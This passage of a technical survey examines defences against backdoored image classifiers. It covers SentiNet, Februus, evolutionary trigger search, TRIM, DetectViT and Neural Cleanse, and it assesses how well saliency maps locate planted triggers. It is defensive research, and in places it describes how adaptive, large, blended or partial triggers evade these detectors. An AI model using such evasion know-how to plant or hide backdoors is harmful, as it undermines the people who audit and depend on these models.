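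Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, made a similar comparison with chest X-rays. Their dataset has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. They put black squares, from 1 × 1 to 4 × 4 pixels, on 40% of the training images. With a 3 × 3 square, the network at its best gave the attacker's chosen disease a probability of at least 0.6 in 99.9% of triggered images that did not show that disease. It performed about as well on clean images as a network trained without the trigger.

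Nwadike and colleagues then drew maps for one X-ray, with and without the trigger, after 1, 4 and 12 epochs (passes through the training data). In the last convolutional layer, the map of the clean image centred on the lungs. Adding the trigger shifted the map towards the breastbone, where the trigger was, at all three epochs. Maps from a middle layer marked the trigger more closely, especially after epochs 1 and 4. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that earlier layers are better at detecting a simple feature like a few black pixels. The two layers' feature maps have the same dimensions, so a finer grid cannot explain the difference.

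Nwadike and colleagues demonstrated this on a single image and did not measure how accurately the map marked the trigger. A defender also rarely has a clean copy of the suspicious image for comparison. A radiologist might still distrust a diagnosis if the map highlights an irrelevant spot. But the map could look reasonable if the trigger lies where a disease would normally show, a case that Nwadike and colleagues did not investigate.

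### SentiNet tests the region on other images

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) relies on the fact that most triggers, like adversarial patches, determine the classifier's output regardless of what else is in the picture. An ordinary object rarely does that when it is cut out and pasted into another photo. The detector runs this cut-and-paste test automatically and needs no examples of attacks.

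SentiNet first looks for other classes the suspicious photo might belong to. It splits the photo into segments with selective search, an algorithm that groups pixels by the edges and patterns in a scene, and runs the network on each segment. It keeps the two labels the network predicts with the most confidence, excluding its label for the whole photo. For a stop sign with a sticker, one of them may well be "stop sign", since some segments contain the sign without the sticker.

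SentiNet then computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps the area above 15% of the map's maximum. This mask often covers too much. In one face-recognition example, it covered both the trigger and the person's face. SentiNet therefore makes a mask for each of two rival classes and subtracts each one separately from the first mask. If the face supports a rival identity, the subtraction removes the face and leaves the trigger. SentiNet tests the original mask and both reduced masks.

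For each mask, SentiNet cuts the region out of the suspicious image, pastes it onto 100 clean images, and counts how many the network then gives the suspicious image's label. A high count may mean an attack, or only that the region is large enough to change the label by covering the object underneath. To distinguish the two, SentiNet repeats the test with an inert pattern, usually random noise, in place of the region's content and records the network's average confidence. If the confidence stays high, the region covers little that matters for classification, so its content must have changed the labels.

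A hypothetical example shows why both measurements are necessary. Suppose a region from a suspicious stop sign changes the label of 95 out of 100 clean images to "speed limit", and noise in the same place leaves the average confidence at 0.90. The region changes the labels without hiding much of the images, as a trigger would. A region from an ordinary speed-limit sign changes only 10 of the 100 labels, and noise again leaves the confidence at 0.90, so this region is probably harmless. A third region, from a close-up of a lorry, changes 80 labels, but noise lowers the confidence to 0.35, so it probably changes the labels by hiding the objects in the other images.

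SentiNet derives its threshold from clean images. It takes the same two measurements from them, fits a curve along the outer edge of the results, and flags any image that lies too far beyond the curve. The limit is the average distance from the curve among the clean images that lie beyond it.

Chou and colleagues tested the detector on two backdoored networks and on an ordinary ImageNet network, which they attacked with the "toaster" patch. The detection rates below include only attacks that fooled the network.

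| Network | Attack | Attacks detected (%) | Clean images wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Backdoor, square trigger | 99.2 | 0.3 |
| Road signs | Backdoor, yellow flower | 85.0 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet | One adversarial patch | 98.5 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet | Two adversarial patches | 99.2 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet | Printed patch on video | 93.7 | 9.8 |

The road-sign detector did worst, raising false alarms on about one in eight clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to its coarser Grad-CAM maps, which have 12 × 12 cells instead of the face network's 16 × 16. The difference is not large, so there may be other causes. In the video test of a banana with and without a printed patch, a majority vote over several frames removed all the errors.

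Chou and colleagues also tested SentiNet against an attacker who knows about it. They optimized patches both to fool the classifier and to reduce the Grad-CAM signal over the patch. At the best balance between the two goals, both succeeded only about 10% of the time. Making the patch larger worked better. Partly transparent patches that covered more than 35% of the image could pass as clean while keeping a 90% attack success rate.

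### Februus removes the region and repaints it

A self-driving car has to act on its camera images, even when they look suspicious. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) presents a defence designed for such systems. It removes the most salient region of every image, repaints the gap, and passes the result to the backdoored network, without checking whether the image contains a trigger.

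The removal step scales the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class from 0 to 1 and covers everything above a threshold with a box of neutral colour. A lower threshold removes a larger area. For each task, the defender chooses the threshold once, taking the lowest one that loses less than 2% accuracy on clean test images. The experiments used thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8.

Leaving the removed area unfilled can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%, so Februus fills it using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains an image generator against networks trained to distinguish its output from real photos. One network checks the whole picture, and another only the filled area. The generator learns by filling boxes of random size and position in the training photos, so the defender needs neither labels nor an example of the trigger.

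Doan and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR-10 photos, German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces. The triggers included a flower, a sticky note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo.

| Task | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Accuracy on repainted triggered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.25 | 90.79 | 90.18 | 90.08 |
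| German signs | 100 | 0.00 | 96.78 | 95.13 | 96.64 |
| Belgian signs | 100 | 0.12 | 97.04 | 95.60 | 96.98 |
| Faces | 100 | 0.00 | 91.86 | 91.79 | 91.78 |

On both sets of traffic signs, accuracy after repainting was lower for clean images than for triggered ones. A likely reason is that Februus removes the most salient region, which is part of the sign in a clean image but mostly the trigger in a triggered one.

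The CIFAR-10 trigger covered 8 × 8 of 32 × 32 pixels, about 6% of the image. Doan and colleagues also enlarged the sticky note on the German signs until it covered a quarter of the image. Februus could still remove the trigger at that size, and attack success was only 1.93%. But accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image, and dropped to 80.61% at the largest size, because the GAN had too little of the sign left to reconstruct it well.

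Februus is also fast enough for a moving car, adding 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. Chou and colleagues estimate that SentiNet takes 2.5 seconds, mostly for selective search, while Doan and colleagues report that it takes 23.3 seconds on the same task.

### Searching for the smallest region that works

Februus works only if a single threshold produces a region that contains the whole trigger. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses Grad-CAM only as a rough guide. The method selects the regions with a weight above 0.7, draws a rectangle around them, enlarges it, and searches inside it for the smallest area that behaves like a trigger.

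The search starts with 40 random rectangles, each described by its position, height and width. In every generation, an evolutionary algorithm creates variants by adding a fraction of the difference between two other rectangles, and keeps a variant if it scores higher than the original. A rectangle $u$ with area $s$, in an image with area $S$, has the score

$$\text{fitness}(u) = 1000\,a + 1000\,b - \frac{s^2}{S}.$$

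Here $a$ is 1 if covering the rectangle with the image's average colour changes the label, and 0 otherwise. In the second term, $b$ is the share of ten clean images that take on the suspicious image's label in the paste test. The last term penalizes large rectangles.

For example, in a 160 × 160 image, a 40 × 40 rectangle around a trigger might pass both tests completely. The size penalty is $1600^2/25{,}600 = 100$, so the score is 1,900. An 80 × 80 rectangle around the same trigger would have a penalty of 1,600 and score 400, so the search moves towards the smaller one. If an ordinary face loses its label only when an 80 × 80 rectangle covers it, and pasting that rectangle changes no other labels, the score is −600. The method treats an image as clean if the best score is below zero.

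The search stops after at most 100 generations. The method then pastes the region onto a set of clean images and classes it as a trigger if it changes the labels of more than half of them. Zhou and colleagues do not use SentiNet's inert pattern, but their size penalty partly serves the same purpose by discouraging rectangles that would hide the objects underneath.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with Februus on three backdoored networks. One was a ResNet20 that classified traffic signs and had a 2 × 2 yellow block as its trigger. The other two recognized faces.

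| Measure | Defence | ResNet20 (%) | VGG16 (%) | MobileNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | None | 99.18 | 100 | 99.39 |
| Attack success | Februus | 0.49 | 92.83 | 3.48 |
| Attack success | Evolutionary search | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Clean accuracy | None | 99.97 | 95.52 | 93.30 |
| Clean accuracy | Februus | 77.02 | 89.59 | 75.56 |
| Clean accuracy | Evolutionary search | 99.97 | 94.77 | 93.10 |

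Februus failed almost completely on VGG16. According to Zhou and colleagues, Grad-CAM did not cover all of the relatively large trigger, and the remaining part still worked. Februus also reduced clean accuracy on German traffic signs by 23 percentage points, while Doan and colleagues had measured a loss of less than two points on the same type of sign with a different network. The size of the gap is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and Februus is sensitive to its threshold and the quality of its GAN. But the near-perfect results of the original tests apparently do not hold for every network.

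The two groups' results also differ for multiple triggers. Zhou and colleagues pasted two or three copies of a trigger onto face images and found attack success rates of 28.5% and 50.9% after Februus. Doan and colleagues had measured 0.32% for a trigger made of separate pieces. The rates may differ because each complete copy can activate the backdoor alone, so Februus has to remove all of them, while a trigger made of pieces may stop working when one is missing. The evolutionary search blocked every attack with two or three copies.

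Defenders can also use a trigger they have found to repair the network. Zhou and colleagues paste the extracted trigger onto two clean images from each class, keep the correct labels, and retrain for three epochs. This reduced attack success to zero in all three networks without lowering clean accuracy. Another version updates only the batch-normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network using averages collected in training. Running triggered images through the network updates these averages without any labels. With one image per class, attack success fell to 0.26% in one network and 0.02% in another.

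Zhou and colleagues show that changing a network's batch-normalization layers can disable a backdoor. They also conclude that the backdoor is hidden in those layers, but their experiments don't show that it has to be there, because their own VGG16 network had no such layers and its backdoor still worked every time.

### The compact-trigger assumption

SentiNet, Februus and the evolutionary search all assume that the trigger is compact and dominates the decision. A defender can cut out a compact trigger without losing most of the scene. A trigger that dominates the decision appears bright on the Grad-CAM map and changes the labels of other images when pasted onto them.

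For attacks with physical objects, it is reasonable to assume that the trigger is confined to a small area of the image. Zhou and colleagues point out that a camera's distance and angle, or a change in the light, can destroy a faint trigger, while a solid sticker is more likely to survive. The argument is weaker for a service that accepts image files directly, because an attacker could spread a faint trigger over the whole image.

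A compact trigger does not always dominate the saliency map, either. Doan and colleagues built a partial backdoor into a face-recognition network, whose trigger was meant to work only on photos of 50 chosen people out of 170. It succeeded on 97.95% of those photos and on up to 17.7% of photos of other people. Februus reduced the success rate on the chosen people to 15.24%, much less thoroughly than in the main tests, and accuracy on their repainted photos was 83.61%.

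The paste test could miss such a trigger. If the clean images represent all 170 people equally, about 29% show one of the chosen 50. Even at the highest success rates that Doan and colleagues measured, the trigger would change about 41% of the labels, less than the majority that Zhou and colleagues require. Chou and colleagues say that attacks that work only on particular images would need a different detection step.

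### Successors since 2025

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) places SentiNet and Februus among defences that check or clean inputs while a model is in use, which helps when retraining or inspecting the model is impractical. Several newer defences of this type do not use Grad-CAM. According to *SemPurify* (2026), SampDetox uses structural similarity to find highly visible triggers, then applies strong noise to those areas. ZIP restores images with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, but the restoration can alter fine details.

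*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines the repainting used in Februus with a form of occlusion. Its method, TRIM, needs only the classifier's output label. TRIM divides the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model, repaints one region at a time, and flags a region if the label changes. It then repaints all the flagged regions together. Repainting fills a region with plausible content instead of the grey square of ordinary occlusion, so the altered image looks more like a real photo.

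Across several datasets and attacks, TRIM reduced attack success to 1.16% at best, and clean accuracy was at most 87.87%. It still depends on the trigger being fairly small. TRIM skips large regions because an important object can change the label just as a trigger can, so it would miss a trigger that fills a large region. It can also miss triggers when an image contains more than one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy note that repainting a weak trigger has no effect on the label while a stronger one remains. By the same logic, if an image has two equally strong triggers, repainting either one alone would leave the label unchanged, and TRIM would flag neither.

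The attention weights in a vision transformer can also serve as maps. The network divides an image into tiles and uses many attention heads. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tiles, which determines how much information it takes from each one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DetectViT* that the heads usually concentrate on different places in a clean image. A visible, compact trigger draws nearly all of them to the same spot. A faint trigger blended into the whole image causes some heads to spread their attention widely and others to focus on a few tiles.

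DetectViT therefore calculates two scores in every layer and keeps the highest value of each. The first is the average cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of heads. For example, if two heads assign four tiles the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), their similarity is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. If a trigger gives both heads identical weights, the similarity rises to 1.

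The second score is the variance of the heads' entropy, which measures how widely each one spreads its attention:

$$H_h = -\sum_i w_{h,i}\log w_{h,i}.$$

The two heads in the example have the same entropy, so the variance is 0. If one head puts all its weight on a single tile and the other divides its weight equally among four, their entropies are 0 and 1.39, and the variance is 0.48. DetectViT flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above that score's average over 64 to 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset.

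Huang and colleagues tested DetectViT on four attacks, three with compact triggers and one with a blended trigger. On a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it detected all the triggered images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. TeCo, a 2023 detector that checks how common types of corruption affect an image's label, detected 99.2% of the triggered images but also flagged 39.52% of the clean ones. Unlike the defences based on Grad-CAM, DetectViT does not need a compact trigger, because its second score measures the uneven effect of a blended one. It requires access to the network's attention weights but adds almost no computation.

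*When Attention Betrays* (2026) follows the same two steps as Februus, with attention in place of Grad-CAM, to defend models that control robots from camera images. It finds tiles with abnormal attention patterns in the model's internal representation, then reconstructs the image without the trigger. The defence does not require retraining the robot's model.

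## How accurately do saliency maps mark a known trigger?

A planted trigger gives researchers something close to a correct answer to compare a saliency map with, because they know where the trigger is and that adding it changes the label. A map for the target class should therefore be bright over the trigger and dark elsewhere. With an ordinary photo, nobody knows for certain which pixels decided the label. The tests of SentiNet, Februus and the evolutionary search mostly measured how well the whole defence worked, not how well the Grad-CAM map outlined the trigger.

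### Two scores for a map

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the set $T$ of trigger pixels with the set $H$ of pixels that the map highlights:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap H|}{|T \cup H|}.$$

The intersection over union is 1 if the highlighted pixels and the trigger pixels coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose a 64 × 64 trigger lies wholly inside a highlighted 96 × 96 square. The intersection is the trigger, with 4,096 pixels, and the union is the square, with 9,216, so the score is 0.44. A highlighted 43 × 43 square inside the trigger gets almost the same score, 1,849/4,096 or 0.45. A defender would much prefer the first map, because cutting out its highlighted square removes the whole trigger, while cutting out the smaller square leaves more than half of it.

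To calculate the IoU, someone has to choose how bright a pixel must be to count as highlighted. Pixel-wise correlation avoids that choice by using the map's values $m_i$ directly:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}.$$

Here $t_i$ is 1 inside the trigger and 0 outside, and the bars mark averages over the photo. If each square is evenly bright against a dark background, the large one scores 0.63 and the small one 0.66 in a photo of 224 × 224 pixels. So correlation also fails to show a defender which of the two maps is safer to use.

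### Seven methods on 36 backdoored networks

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) tested the input gradient, Grad-CAM, occlusion and four other methods. Guided backpropagation computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. Feature ablation alters fixed groups of pixels, one group at a time. LIME covers many different parts of the photo, fits a weighted sum to the resulting probabilities, and uses the weights as importance scores.

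The 36 networks were versions of VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Half had a single target class and a grey square trigger with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape.

Lin and colleagues ran an edge-detection algorithm on each map and drew the smallest rectangle around all the edges it found. They calculated the IoU between this rectangle and the trigger. They also filled the rectangle with pixels from the original photo and measured how often this restored the correct label, which they call the recovering rate. The averages below cover the six VGG16 and six AlexNet networks with one target class.

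| Method | IoU, VGG16 | Recovering rate, VGG16 (%) | IoU, AlexNet | Recovering rate, AlexNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.43 | 68 | 0.59 | 87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 70 | 0.46 | 72 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 39 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 72 | 0.41 | 62 |
| Occlusion | 0.35 | 44 | 0.39 | 71 |
| Feature ablation | 0.43 | 64 | 0.38 | 73 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 81 | 0.42 | 79 |

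No method had the best IoU on every network. LIME had the best recovering rate on 8 of the 18 networks with one target class and 14 of the 18 with eight, and Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. LIME seldom misses the trigger, but it often marks much else as well. Its rectangle matched the trigger exactly on some images, but its average IoU is unremarkable. For triggers that differed in shape, the average was only 0.13 to 0.18, even though the recovering rates were 75% to 100%. The rectangles in those cases were probably several times larger than the triggers. An oversized rectangle doesn't lower the recovering rate, since a rectangle around the whole photo would restore the original.

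Grad-CAM's performance depended heavily on the network. The region it marked covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50, where the recovering rate averaged more than 88%, but only a small area inside the trigger on VGG16 and AlexNet. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why Februus failed on their VGG16 network.

Other methods also did poorly on large triggers. On VGG16, the input gradient marked only the edges of a large square, and for squares in the corner its recovering rate fell from 73% at the smallest size to 24% at the largest. Occlusion on VGG16 had an IoU of 0.54 for the largest square when it was in the corner, but 0.10 when its position varied. Lin and colleagues attributed this to occlusion moving its window in fixed steps. They also found an AlexNet image where the rectangle covered almost the entire trigger, but the few trigger pixels outside it still produced the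 wrong label.

### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

A pasted square has sharp borders, so a map that only traces outlines will mark part of it. Lin and colleagues had no baseline to show how much this contributes to a score. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes one. As a preliminary to its study of twelve triggers with human participants, it compares 16 methods with a plain edge detector, which uses only the photo and no information about the network.

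They used a ResNet-50 and a VGG19 with the same planted triggers, which were 64 × 64 patches showing images such as a smiley face or a strawberry. They had blurred the patches' borders during training so that the networks would not simply learn to react to sharp edges. For 100 triggered images, they calculated the pixel-wise correlation between each map and the patch's true location.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The input gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling did somewhat better than the edge detector on average. The others, including integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM, did not. The conditions were favourable because the defender already had images containing the trigger.

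Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several. They knew of no earlier debugging test that had included occlusion, but Lin and colleagues' test had, and occlusion did much worse in it. The different scoring methods may explain some of the gap. Occlusion produces evenly filled blocks, which correlate well with a solid patch, and Casper and colleagues, unlike Lin and colleagues, did not reduce the map to a rectangle around its edges.

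### How exact is the ground truth?

In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to Lin and colleagues' test. The first concerns the scoring. Lin and colleagues used the absolute values of the gradients for only some methods, selected highlighted pixels with a fixed brightness threshold, and scored a rectangle instead of the pixels. Ya and colleagues use absolute values throughout, select the brightest pixels, as many as the trigger contains, and calculate the IoU from those pixels.

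Their other, more fundamental objection is that a network trained on one trigger may respond to other patterns, or to just part of the trigger. If the trigger has 16 pixels and the network relies on 4 of them, a map that marks exactly those 4 is correct but has an IoU of only 0.25.

To look for such patterns, Ya and colleagues optimized 1,000 patterns to produce the target class in backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. Many were far from the planted trigger and worked better than it. The maps also scored differently on some of these synthesized triggers. On CIFAR-10, LIME's IoU was between 0.96 and 0.99 for the planted triggers but between 0.07 and 0.31 for the synthesized ones. Errors in the map don't explain all of that drop, because an optimized pattern may contain pixels that contribute nothing. Some of the patterns may also exploit ordinary adversarial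 weaknesses, which networks without a backdoor also have.

Their remedy is to train a network that responds to the planted trigger and as little else as possible. In each round, an inner search looks for the most effective rival trigger. If $m$ is the mask of the planted trigger and $y_t$ the target class, the search chooses a mask $m'$ and a pattern $t'$ to minimize

$$L\big(f((1-m') \otimes x + m' \otimes t'),\, y_t\big) + \mu\,|m'|, \qquad |m' \cap m| \le \tau\,|m|.$$

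The symbol $\otimes$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term favors patterns that produce the target class, the second favors small patterns, and the constraint limits the overlap with the planted trigger. The outer step then updates the network so that the rival pattern no longer produces the target class, while the planted trigger still produces that class and clean images keep their correct labels.

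On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of effective patterns that overlapped sufficiently with the planted trigger from 42% to 100%. But accuracy on clean images fell from 91.73% to 78.33% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.57% to 93.89% on traffic signs. Ya and colleagues consider the loss harmless because the networks exist only to test saliency methods, but it makes them less like the networks a defender has to inspect.

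The table gives each method's average rank by IoU on traffic signs, where 1 is best.

| Method | Lin and colleagues' scoring | Corrected scoring | Synthesized triggers | Specially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.50 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.75 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
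| Occlusion | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.25 | 2.75 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| LIME | 6.50 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Correcting the scoring moved LIME from joint last to first. Retraining the network to ignore rival triggers then did not change the order of the top three, so for these methods the scoring procedure mattered more than the inexact ground truth. Grad-CAM may have ranked poorly partly because the images and triggers were small. It stretches its map from a coarse grid, so the few brightest pixels can easily miss a trigger only a few pixels wide. Under the corrected scoring, the input gradient and guided backpropagation had identical IoUs for every planted trigger. The two methods should produce different maps, so guided backpropagation may not have run as intended.

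*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) warns that how researchers process a map and which prediction they choose to explain can distort comparisons between methods.

Comparing a saliency map with the trigger's location tests only one kind of backdoor, even when the location is known exactly. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, computed guided-backpropagation maps for triggered images and then fed the network the maps instead of the images. With BadNets, and with a variant whose trigger changes position, the network's decision changed little, so the marked trigger was enough by itself. With a trigger tailored to each image, or one that warps the whole image, the decision changed considerably even though the maps had highlighted the backdoor, because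 those backdoors depend on the rest of the image. Ordinary predictions rely both on features that work alone and on features that need context, so a good score on patch triggers is weak evidence about how well a map handles the second kind.

### Does the map depend on the network at all?

A map can overlap a trigger without revealing anything about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. The predicted labels soon become meaningless, so a map that explains them should change too. The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

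The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. Their maps also looked the most like the output of an edge detector. Grad-CAM did not pass clearly on every measure, though. On an ImageNet network, its maps from before and after randomization were about as similar as those of the two failed methods when compared using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity.

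When most of the network's weights were randomized, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched those in the original map. The formula includes each pixel's distance from the baseline, so the photo shapes the map whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

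A saliency method should pass these tests, but passing doesn't show that it marks triggers accurately. Grad-CAM passed but came last in most of Ya and colleagues' rankings. Guided Grad-CAM, which failed, had the highest average IoU on VGG16 in Lin and colleagues' test. A defender can't easily interpret that high IoU, because part of it may come from the trigger's visible outline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the randomization test, arguing that the choice of task can confound it. The paper describes tasks on which guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient do equally well in a modified version of the test. Researchers still use the original version. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new vision transformer, whose maps changed greatly when its weights were randomized.

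### Why guided backpropagation survives random weights

Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation that covers guided backpropagation and several similar methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output back from layer to layer. These methods all discard certain negative terms. With random weights, the remaining terms tend to point in the same direction as the input, so the map becomes a copy of the photo.

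A layer with two inputs and eight neurons shows how this happens. Suppose the neurons' weights point in eight evenly spaced directions and the input is (1, 0). A ReLU neuron is active only if its weights point to the same side as the input, which leaves three: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the signals coming back from higher layers are 1, 1 and −1, the ordinary gradient is

$$(1, 0) + (0.71, 0.71) - (0.71, -0.71) = (1, 1.42),$$

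which points about 55 degrees away from the input. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal and gets (1.71, 0.71), less than 23 degrees away. With a great many neurons pointing in all directions, the remaining sideways parts cancel out.

Zheng and colleagues prove this for a random network with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they show that good alignment in a higher layer improves alignment in the layer below, provided the weights have equal length and are at right angles. Random weights nearly meet these conditions, but trained weights are further from meeting them. In a trained VGG16, the maps copied less of the photo, keeping the edges of a bird but losing the leaves and branches behind it.

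They also tested their account against three earlier ones:

- Nie and colleagues had explained guided backpropagation as partial recovery of the input, assuming weights drawn from a normal distribution. Zheng and colleagues found that weights spread evenly over all directions worked just as well, while a distribution that favours some directions worked worse.
- Sixt and colleagues had shown that multiplying many matrices without negative entries drives every backward signal towards the same direction, so that changes in the top layers have no effect. Zheng and colleagues set most of the top-layer weights to zero instead of randomizing them, and the maps lost much of their content.
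- Binder and colleagues had attributed the stable maps to large activations that survive randomization. Starting from the largest or the smallest tenth of the active neurons in the higher layers made no difference to the maps.

These experiments support the new account, though most of them used a single architecture. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show the input information a network uses and should not be read as importance scores. If so, a bright trigger means that the trigger's visual content reaches the upper layers. A defender would need other evidence, such as SentiNet's paste test, to show that the trigger causes the wrong label.

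### Other planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested saliency maps on known flaws other than triggers. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds and classified 97% of them correctly when they contained no animal. The maps from 15 saliency methods mostly emphasized the background.

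How strongly they did so depends on the mask used for comparison. Against a mask that gives all the importance to the background, most methods had an SSIM of 0.44 to 0.70 (1 means identical), but two variants of the input gradient scored below 0.08. Against a second mask, weighted by each method's own map of the background alone, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The second comparison is partly circular, since each method is scored against a mask made from its own output.

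The maps were less useful for other faults. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, then compared the maps for those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The two sets of maps had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99, so they gave little indication of which labels were wrong. Random weights in the higher layers again had little effect on the maps from some methods that alter backpropagation. For images unlike the training data, some maps closely resembled those from a network trained on that kind of image.

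They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photos, predicted labels and maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The maps were made with the input gradient, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a photo.

| Classifier | Input gradient, median rating | SmoothGrad, median rating | Integrated gradients, median rating |
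|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with the background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the shortcut classifier highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A backdoored network doesn't make such visible errors on clean images. The flaw was also visible on the maps the participants had. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that explanations seem to work poorly when the user doesn't know which shortcut to expect.

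Denain and Steinhardt audited visualizations in 2022. According to Casper and colleagues, the audit compared attributions from clean networks with those from faulty ones. A useful method should make the two look different, but according to the audit's title, transparency methods "struggle to detect anomalous behavior". The comparison requires training several networks, whereas a trigger test needs only one.

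## Can explanations expose a backdoored network without a triggered image?

A company that buys a finished traffic-sign classifier may have some clean photos, but it is unlikely to have a photo with the trigger or a clean copy of the network. It can still compare the network's classes with one another. In most demonstrations the attacker has one target class, so if a measurement is similar for 42 kinds of sign and very different for the 43rd, the 43rd may be the target. Two methods from 2019 make this kind of comparison. Neural Cleanse measures how small a pattern can be and still make the network predict each class, and NeuronInspect measures properties of each class's saliency map.

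The comparison depends on most classes being normal. If an attacker planted triggers that target more than half of them, the target classes would determine what counts as typical, and none would stand out.

### Searching every class for a trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues based Neural Cleanse on trigger inversion. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, describe it as the first method to assess how vulnerable a network is to backdoors. For each class $c$, it looks for a mask $m$, which determines where to alter an image, and a pattern $p$, which determines what to put there. An optimizer adjusts both while the network's weights stay fixed:

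$$\min_{m,p}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f((1-m)\otimes x + m\otimes p),\, c\big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i |m_i|.$$

Ya and colleagues searched for rival triggers using the same two terms, with $\lambda$ here weighting the penalty on large masks. They already knew the target class, but a buyer has to try every class.

An ordinary class needs a large mask, because a pattern that makes the network label every photo a speed-limit sign must cover or imitate much of a sign. For the backdoor's target class, a pattern about the size of the trigger is enough.

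Suppose a network has ten classes, and the search produces masks of 20, 90, 92, 96, 98, 102, 104, 106, 108 and 110 pixels. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 10, 8, 4, 2, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 7. Multiplying this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed, gives 10.4. The smallest mask therefore has an anomaly index of 80/10.4, or 7.7, far above the threshold of 2. The next smallest has an index below 1.

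A test based on the mean and standard deviation would be weaker. For these ten masks they are 92.6 and 25.0, so the smallest mask is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. An extreme value hardly affects the median, but it inflates the standard deviation so much that, with ten classes, no value can be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

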